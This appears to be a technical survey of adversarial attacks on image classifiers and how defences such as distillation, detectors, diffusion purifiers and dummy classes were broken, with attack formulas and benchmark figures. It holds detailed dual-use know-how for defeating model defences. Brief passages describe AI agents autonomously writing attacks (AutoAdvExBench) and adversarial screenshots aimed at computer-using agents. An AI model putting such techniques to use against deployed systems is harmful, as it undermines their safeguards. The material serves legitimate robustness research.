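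Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *AttackBench*, testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks with a limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest change that any of the attacks found, with 100% for a perfect match. In L2, DDN came first on both CIFAR-10, where it scored 92.9%, and ImageNet, and FMN was in the top five on both. The L∞ version of the Carlini and Wagner attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10. It scored 62.5%, slightly below the one-step fast gradient sign method, and failed to find any adversarial example for about one image in seven.

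That ranking reflects the limit on computation as much as the attack. Most implementations of the Carlini and Wagner attack allow 10,000 steps for each value of c, and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the whole search to stay within the limit. Some versions also compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which makes them reach the limit sooner. An attack's code can matter more than its design. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that Auto-PGD's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 26% when they switched from one software library to another.

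## Defences that hide the gradient

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed to protect any neural network classifier. Distillation needs only one extra round of training, and the attacks of the time almost never succeeded against it. But the distilled networks still had adversarial examples, and these were not much further from the original images than before. Distillation had mainly disrupted the gradient calculation that attackers used to find them, and many later defences have failed in the same way.

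### How defensive distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. The small network learns from the large one's probabilities, which carry more information than plain labels. For a badly written 7, they might be 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and adds a temperature, T, to the softmax function:

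probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all classes j).

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. Logits of 5 and 0 give 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images, still at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as "soft" labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
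4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Soft labels were meant to keep the second network from fitting its training images too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples might lie.

In early tests, defensive distillation sharply reduced the success of attacks. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, attacked a digit classifier with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. The attack fooled the ordinary network on 88.03% of images and a network distilled at temperature T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%. In an earlier test with JSMA, an attack that alters pixels two at a time, distillation had cut the success rate from 97% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner give the original JSMA results as 91% at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

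There is no reason to doubt these measurements, since Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they ran JSMA at rising temperatures. Papernot and McDaniel concluded only that distillation mitigates the two attacks they named. It would be a mistake to infer that it also stops attacks nobody had tried.

### Why the older attacks failed

To give a class a probability of 99.3% at T = 100, a network needs a logit gap of 500, instead of the 5 it needs at T = 1. The second network therefore learns logits about 100 times as large, and step 4 then removes the division by T. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

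With a gap of 500 between the logits, a wrong class has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the wrong class's probability as 0 and the correct class's as exactly 1. A softmax probability p changes with its own logit at a rate of p·(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities therefore has no direction to move in. This stopped the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, DeepFool, and the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used.

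The remedy is to divide the logits by T again inside the attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, and also slightly changed how JSMA selects pixels. The modified attack reached its target label on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of digits and had to change more pixels, though they had tuned it for distilled networks.

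The version of JSMA that uses logits, which don't vanish, failed for a different reason. It looks for pixels that raise the target's logit while lowering the sum of all the others. If a change raises the target's logit by 10 but also moves a very unlikely class from −100 to −85, that class's probability stays practically zero. The sum of the other logits may still have risen, in which case the attack rejects a useful change. Carlini and Wagner argue that larger logits make this flaw worse. That can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every logit by 100 wouldn't change which pixels JSMA chooses. The distilled network's logits must also differ in their pattern.

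Carlini and Wagner write that distillation still works against the fast gradient sign method after the division by T, and that they cannot explain why.

### The new attacks and the transfer test

The margin loss avoids both problems because it uses logits and compares the target only with the highest-scoring other class. All three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives mean distances for random target labels.

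| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for the digits, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances of the adversarial examples by about 80%. The average L∞ change there was still only about 6/255, less than the 8/255 budget that later became standard. Temperature had no visible effect on robustness. Its correlation with the mean L2 distance on digits was −0.05 between T = 1 and T = 100.

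"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" gives a second way to break distillation, which uses no gradient from the defended network. The attacker makes adversarial examples with a high confidence margin, κ, on an ordinary network and tries them on the defended one. Such examples often work even on models of a different type, so a defence that doesn't stop them isn't secure. Distillation only raised the κ needed for reliable transfer from 20 to 40.

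The transfer test is useful against any defence that interferes with gradients, but it works better for breaking a defence than for confirming one. Examples may fail to transfer simply because the two networks have different weak points. If they do transfer, the tester still has to check how much the inputs were changed, because a higher κ requires a larger change.

### Shattered gradients

A defence masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist near an input but following the gradients does not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes masking unavoidable. It sorts these cases by cause into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and gives attackers a way to overcome each.

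A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no useful slope or because of numerical errors like those in distillation. For example, suppose the two-pixel model, which errs once 2·d1 + d2 reaches 1, first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the original pixel values are whole tenths. Rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts at the original image never moves. A tester would report that the model withstands any budget. But an L∞ change of 0.35 is enough to cause an error, because both changes round up to 0.4 and 2·d1 + d2 becomes 1.2. Without the rounding, the smallest change needed was 0.333.

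Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model exactly as it is, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If the step g returns something close to its input, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, this gives a gradient of (2, 1). Steps of 0.1 in both pixels raise the sum to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, so the fourth step succeeds. An attack usually needs more steps with an approximate gradient. The attacker also has to keep the real defence in the forward pass, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all.

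The choice of stand-in can decide the result. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. With one compressor, accuracy was 78.8% under white-box PGD, 10.9% under BPDA with the identity function, and 1.0% under BPDA with a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another. With two other compressors, which produce more realistic images, accuracy fell little under the same adaptive attacks, so the result does not show that every defence of this type is weak.

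*Attacking the Spike* (2022) reports a similar result for spiking neural networks, whose units either fire or don't and so have no useful slope. Auto-PGD's success rate depended greatly on the stand-in used for the slope, and the worst stand-in varied between experiments.

Gradients can also shatter in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones. The task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁴³. The software stored this probability as zero, so the gradient vanished. The gradient did not vanish for a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1.

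Mahmood and colleagues found that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left one network at 100% accuracy even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. With an untargeted version of the margin loss, accuracy at that budget was zero. Some of the apparent robustness was real, since the network kept 92.1% accuracy at 32/255 under the margin attack. But masking also hid a serious weakness at small budgets in a second network, whose training data included ambiguous marks. At 8/255, its accuracy was 30.4% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the margin attack.

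### Stochastic gradients

Some defences change the image or the network at random each time they run, so the gradient changes too. Suppose the true slope of the loss for some pixel is 2, and the randomness adds or subtracts 6 with equal probability. A single run gives either 8 or −4, so an attacker who follows it moves the wrong way half the time. The average of 100 runs has a standard error of only 0.6, so it almost always has the right sign.

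Athalye and colleagues use this averaging, called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), to attack the defence's average behaviour. For a random transformation t, it relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

One defence that they broke this way resizes each photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it at random to 331. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its inventors had tested attacks on a few fixed combinations and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". EOT can use a fresh sample of combinations at each step instead of trying them all. Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in the network, and its inventors had tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps reduced its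 accuracy to zero at an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

Even an accurate EOT estimate of the gradient at a point can mislead the attacker if the loss surface is rough, with many small peaks and dips. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, found such surfaces in both random and non-random defences. They smooth the loss by adding small random shifts to the current image, computing the gradient at each shifted point, and following the average. The non-random defence k-Winner-Takes-All replaces the network's usual activation functions with a discontinuous one. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.2% under 100 steps of PGD, and smoothing reduced it to 30.7%. For random defences, they combine smoothing with EOT by averaging over several runs at each shifted point.

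*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who see only a model's scores and estimate gradients from repeated queries. The defence shifts their estimates the same way each time, so averaging cannot correct the error. It kept its performance against EOT and one other adaptive attack. However, an attacker who builds examples on a different model doesn't need those estimates.

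### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence may run a long optimisation of its own before it classifies an image. Computing a gradient through the whole process multiplies many slopes together, and the product may become extremely small or extremely large. For example, a hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred slopes of 2 multiply to about 10³⁰.

The remedy is reparameterisation. Suppose the defence replaces every image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is the generator and z its input, and searches over z. Every image in this search is one that the generator can already produce, so a perfect cleaning step g would leave it alone:

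g(h(z)) = h(z).

The attacker can then ignore the cleaning step and compute gradients through f(h(z)).

Athalye and colleagues used this idea against Defense-GAN, which cleans digits with a generator, and found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. In principle, this reduces the defence's accuracy to zero. In practice, the cleaning step searches imperfectly and often changes images that it should leave alone. This disrupted the attack, so they switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

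### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They attacked the nine methods that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, each under its own threat model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The table shows the four for which they quote an original accuracy.

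| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

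The other three were stochastic activation pruning (0%), a method for detecting adversarial examples (5%), and Defense-GAN (55%). Athalye and colleagues count Defense-GAN as partly broken and the other six as completely broken.

Thermometer encoding shows how masking can also undermine adversarial training. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 in a ten-step code. The steps have no slope, so the inventors designed a special attack for the encoded values and trained against it. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a smooth ramp in place of each step. This reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Training against the weaker attack had not made the network robust to a stronger one. There were signs of this problem in the original tests, where examples transferred from another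 network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Both of the defences that did not obfuscate gradients used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031, and a variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15% at 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below what its inventors had claimed.

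### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Six years later, a new defence again appeared to match adversarial training without using it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from the observation that an attack on a network's final answer barely affects its earlier layers. When an altered picture of a dog makes the network answer "car", most of the layers still contain evidence of a dog. Their defence therefore lets the layers vote:

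1. Make four copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and give them all to the network together.
2. Attach a simple classifier to each of many layers, so that each layer produces its own logits.
3. Combine the logits with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer.

CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for each class is its third-highest score across the layers, or the median in some versions.

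Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" logits of (5, 3), (4, 1) and (0, 20), and an attacker has fooled only the last layer. A plain average gives "dog" 8 and "cat" 3, so the attack succeeds. CrossMax's first subtraction turns the scores into (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing, because each class already has a highest score of 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax chooses "cat". Raising the last layer's "dog" logit further doesn't change either median, so the gradient through that logit is zero.

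Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their defence with the version of AutoAttack designed for random defences, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. They reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained models they listed reached 73.7% and 42.7%. Changes optimised against an ordinary network look like noise, but those optimised against their network looked like the target class, and they hypothesised that models with this property are robust.

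In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and found severe gradient masking. The loss surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the defence's random choices. They also built a version in which every image was certain to have an adversarial example within reach, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

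They then strengthened the attack step by step. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

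Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the real defence. This cut the remaining accuracy by more than a third on both datasets. If CrossMax had made the network truly robust, the examples should have failed. They also tried Auto-PGD with the same averaging and transfer, starting with perturbations three times the permitted size and shrinking them to fit. Accuracy was 10.9% and 13.6% on the two datasets when only images that survived both attacks were counted as safe.

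The results also count against treating interpretable gradients as evidence of robustness. Robust models often have such gradients, but this defence has them too and is not very robust.

None of the techniques was new, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known methods rigorously. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language model agents could do this. Their best-designed agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

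The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported near-zero accuracy for the ensemble defence because of an error in their attack, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The changes therefore grew from 8/255 in the first round to 15.8/255 in the second and 23.6/255 in the third, and could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and corrected their results. For the new version, they saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program.

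Fort ran correctly bounded attacks on a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of its network, and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. That is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6%, but less than half the original 48%.

Fort also questions whether every attack that changes the model's answer should count as a success. At a lecture, the audience saw two altered images and a short list of labels, and mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If people see the new class too, the image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. But two images and a limited choice of answers are weak evidence, and in Zhang and colleagues' own examples only some of the changes resembled anything recognisable.

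## Defences that detect, clean or divert attacked images

An attack can have accurate gradients and still fail because its loss represents the wrong goal. The usual losses measure only whether the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one. Some defences also reject suspicious images, clean every image before classifying it, or add an extra class to which attacked images can be assigned harmlessly. An attack on such a defence needs a loss that covers the whole system.

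### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

Suppose a detector gives each image a score D(x) and rejects the image if the score is above zero. The attacker now needs an image that the classifier labels t and the detector accepts. The simplest approach adds a second penalty, g, to the Carlini and Wagner objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·(f(x + δ) + g(x + δ)).

Here f is the margin loss, and g is positive when the detector rejects the image and zero when it accepts it. The two penalties can be hard to balance. If g is in the thousands and f is around 5, the search works almost entirely on getting past the detector and does little to change the label. The attacker can weight each penalty separately, but must then tune two constants for every image.

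Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, avoided the second constant by treating "adversarial" as one more class. They kept the classifier's N logits and added another:

logit of class N + 1 = (D(x) + 1)·(largest of the N logits).

As long as the largest logit is positive, the combined classifier outputs the extra class exactly when D(x) is above zero. The attacker can then run the ordinary attack on this classifier.

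Suppose the logits are 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "fire engine", the target is "fire engine", and the detector's score is 0.5. The extra logit is (1 + 0.5) × 7 = 10.5, so the margin loss is 10.5 − 2 = 8.5, and the search tries to lower the detector's score. If that score falls to −0.5, the extra logit drops to 3.5. "Cat" is now the target's strongest rival, the loss is 7 − 2 = 5, and the search tries to change the label. The same value of c works in both cases because the extra logit is on the same scale as the others.

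Another way to balance the terms is to work in two stages. Carlini and Wagner did this against a detector that estimates how typical an image's features are of its predicted class. They first found an adversarial example for the classifier alone, then started from that image and added the penalty

g(x′) = max(−log(density of x′) − m, 0),

where m is the median of −log(density) over the training images. The penalty disappears once the image is more typical than half of the training set. Each stage can use its own c.

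### Ten detectors, three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how it was trained, but has to train a substitute on other data and hope that adversarial examples made against the substitute also fool the real detector.

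Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, mainly because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, a network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as its input, caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of natural images.

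The perfect-knowledge attacker got past all ten detectors. The table gives results for those with the clearest figures. Each distance is the mean L2 distance to a targeted adversarial example.

| Detector | Dataset | Zero-knowledge attacks caught | Distance without detector | Distance with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
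| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of features | MNIST | most (no rate given) | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Detection networks added the least protection, unsurprisingly, because a second network also has adversarial examples. The limited-knowledge attacker did almost as well against them. Against the extra-class detector, 98% of examples made on a substitute network transferred, at a distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an unprotected network.

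Some detectors relied on quirks of the dataset. One checked for unusual weight on an image's last principal components, which describe the directions in which natural images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of those digits are nearly always zero and attacks usually change them. On CIFAR-10, it found no detectable difference between original and adversarial images. The density detector also failed on CIFAR-10, giving the adversarial example a higher density score than the original photograph in 80% of cases.

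The dropout detector held up best. It runs the network many times, switching off random units each time, and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the extra-class method, and it still caught 60% of their examples. The detector computes its score from softmax probabilities, so the slope varied too much for any single c to work. They then dropped the detector's score from the loss and instead added up the margin losses for several fixed random versions of the network. An image that every version gives the same wrong label has little variation to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

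A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that dropout was a fairly strong defence. After the second attempt, Carlini and Wagner still described it as the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, because it made the change needed for an attack on CIFAR-10 about five times as large, although people still could not see that change.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

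Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker can build a new attack in response.

By 2020, nearly all new defences had been tested against attacks designed specifically for them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. The inventors of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. The original attacks had usually failed because they used an unsuitable loss function or were run incorrectly.

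Tramèr and colleagues say that a loss should above all be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always gives a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser can return an image that fails as an attack.

**Matching an ordinary image.** One of the thirteen defences, "The Odds are Odd", detects adversarial examples by adding noise and checking how far the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks. Suppose noise reduces a natural image's lead from 8 to 7. PGD makes the lead as large as it can, perhaps 20, and noise reduces it to 5. A minimum-norm attack stops at the decision boundary, where noise turns a lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 6. Both attacked images stand out because noise changes their leads much more than the natural image's, though PGD's lead starts unusually high and the minimum-norm attack's starts unusually low.

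Tramèr and colleagues therefore aimed for ordinary logits. They picked a natural image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂².

The defence's inventors had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of its examples, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When the attack also averaged its loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The inventors' own test had averaged over the noise too, but with the usual loss, which still produced overconfident images.

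Another defence uses adversarial training to train a detector for each class, and accepts the classifier's answer only if the detector for that class agrees. Its inventors tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. This can waste the attack's budget, because raising the "fire engine" detector's score achieves nothing if the classifier answers "dog". Choosing one target class at a time avoids this problem.

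The replacement fixes a target t and maximises

- the lead of t's logit over all others, until it reaches a small constant κ;
- the score of t's own detector, from then on.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack for each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. With the detector set to reject 5% of natural images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defence, which classifies with the detectors alone, it fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so these figures are probably close to the defence's true robust accuracy.

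**Dropping the combined loss.** A third defence rejects an image if noise changes its prediction or if an attack would need too many steps to change its label. Its inventors had attacked it with a sum of four penalties and only one adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could reduce all four together. They made a high-confidence adversarial example x′ and searched the straight line between it and the original:

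x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x.

The search moves back towards x if a point on the line is too far from the boundary, and towards x′ if the point is too sensitive to noise. On CIFAR-10, the search reduced accuracy to 0%, with no detections.

The same study gives these results for defences that don't try to detect attacks. All are for CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

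| Defence | Original accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Takes-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble using error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixing the image with random others | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (deleting and rebuilding pixels), with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |

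The mixing defence scored close to the 42.5% that its base network achieved alone. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same type of network over 40%. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was too weak, here because it handled the randomness badly.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand, because for any fixed attack somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. That argument applies to fixed tools such as AutoAttack, but less to an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

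### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Purification defences run every image through a generative model before classifying it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, did this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Add random noise: x_noisy = √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise.
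2. Remove the noise gradually with the diffusion model.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. The usual attack budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on the same scale. The noise masks the attacker's changes but leaves the object recognisable. Adding more noise would remove more of the attack but also lose more of the picture.

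Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The theorem doesn't establish how close they are at the noise level DiffPure uses, so the case for this defence depends on tests.

Those tests need a lot of computation and memory because each denoising step runs a large network, and the usual way of computing a gradient stores intermediate results from every step. DiffPure adds fresh random noise at the start and again during denoising, so the gradient changes from run to run. *DiffAttack (2023)* also notes that gradients can vanish or explode over so many steps.

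Earlier testers of purification had mostly avoided the problem with BPDA, which calculates the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. This method needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. DiffPure can also protect an existing classifier without retraining it or knowing the attack in advance.

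Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the test had been weak because of its gradients. To compute the gradients, they replaced the long denoising process with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The surrogate was short enough to differentiate directly, and they used its gradients to attack the full defence. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. The table shows how much DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended on the attack.

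| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack with surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| PGD with surrogate gradients | 46.84% |

Adversarially trained networks of the same design kept up to 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, so DiffPure had gone from ahead of them to clearly behind. Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network cut its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, whereas Nie and colleagues had found that the combination helped.

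A related purifier, GDMP, steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the input. Under BPDA, its accuracy was about 75% with or without steering. Under Lee and Kim's attack, it was 38.44% without steering and either 24.06% or 6.88% with steering, depending on the measure of similarity. A plausible reason for the drop is that staying close to the input also preserves the attacker's change.

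Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which repeats the process several times with increasing noise. It reached 55.82% on CIFAR-10, still below adversarial training. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it beat the adversarially trained networks they compared, 42.15% to 39.11%. However, they used only 20 attack steps there instead of 200, so the ImageNet figure may be too high.

Later work with exact gradients supports the lower estimate for DiffPure. *ADBM (2024)* computes these gradients using gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. It puts DiffPure at 45.83% with 100 denoising steps, within about a point of Lee and Kim's result.

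*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concludes that purifiers owe their remaining robustness mostly to randomness, which hides effective attack directions, and have little ability to remove the attack itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purifiers rarely restore the clean image. It also explains why BPDA did so badly against them. BPDA treats a defence as if it returned its input unchanged, which is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression but far from true of diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably.

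Some newer purification papers use the stronger tests. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) proposes a new purifier and tests it with the surrogate process because the adjoint method overestimates robustness.

Attacks have also moved beyond Lp budgets. DiffBreak, by Kassis and colleagues, makes smooth, low-frequency changes that resemble natural image content, so a denoiser leaves them in place. In the tests in *TARO (2026)*, it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That figure isn't comparable with the 46% above, because DiffBreak limits perceptual difference instead of the change to each pixel. *TARO* reports that its own purifier was much more robust, but so far the evidence comes from the same paper.

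*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) retests purifiers on screenshots of web pages, the input to computer-using AI agents. Its attack uses exact gradients through every denoising step and averages over the noise. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 2.5 points and a second one's by another 15, so the standard attack had stopped too early for the second. With a perturbation budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn the whole page grey, yet the two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy in a test on ten pages. Even this attack therefore probably misses some adversarial examples.

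### Dummy classes

A recent defence diverts attacked images into dummy classes. For a problem with K classes, the network has 2K logits, so each real class y has a dummy partner, y + K. During training, clean images get their real label and adversarial examples get the dummy partner of that label. At test time, the defence converts any dummy prediction back to its real class, so an attacked image of a cat that the network classifies as "dummy cat" is still labelled a cat.

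The dummy classes defeat standard losses without hiding any gradients. Suppose the true class is "cat" and an attack has produced logits of 3 for "cat", 8 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog", with every other logit lower. The usual margin between "cat" and its strongest rival is 3 − 8 = −5, which looks like a success, but the defence still outputs "cat" because it counts "dummy cat" as "cat". More steps only raise "dummy cat" further, because training has made it the easiest class to reach.

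Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, start from the correct condition for success:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < the largest of all the other logits.

In the example, the left side is 8 and the right side is 4, so the attack still has a gap of 4 to close. DAWA tries to close it by maximising a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses:

a·CE(z/s, y) + (1 − a)·CE(z/s, y + K), with a = 1/(1 + exp(−b·(z_y − z_{y+K}))).

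CE(z/s, y) is the cross-entropy when the logits are z/s and the label is y. Here s is the gap between the two largest logits, and dividing by it keeps the gradient from vanishing when the network is very confident. The weight a shifts the attack's effort towards whichever of the two safe classes is ahead, and is 0.5 when they are tied. With b = 2 and "cat" ahead by 0.5, a is 0.73. In the example, "dummy cat" is ahead by 5, so almost all the weight goes to pushing it down. The attack treats a and s as constants when it computes the gradient.

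The setting b controls how sharply the weight switches. A very large b makes the attack work on only one class at a time, and in Yu and colleagues' tests it did worse than a value of about 2.

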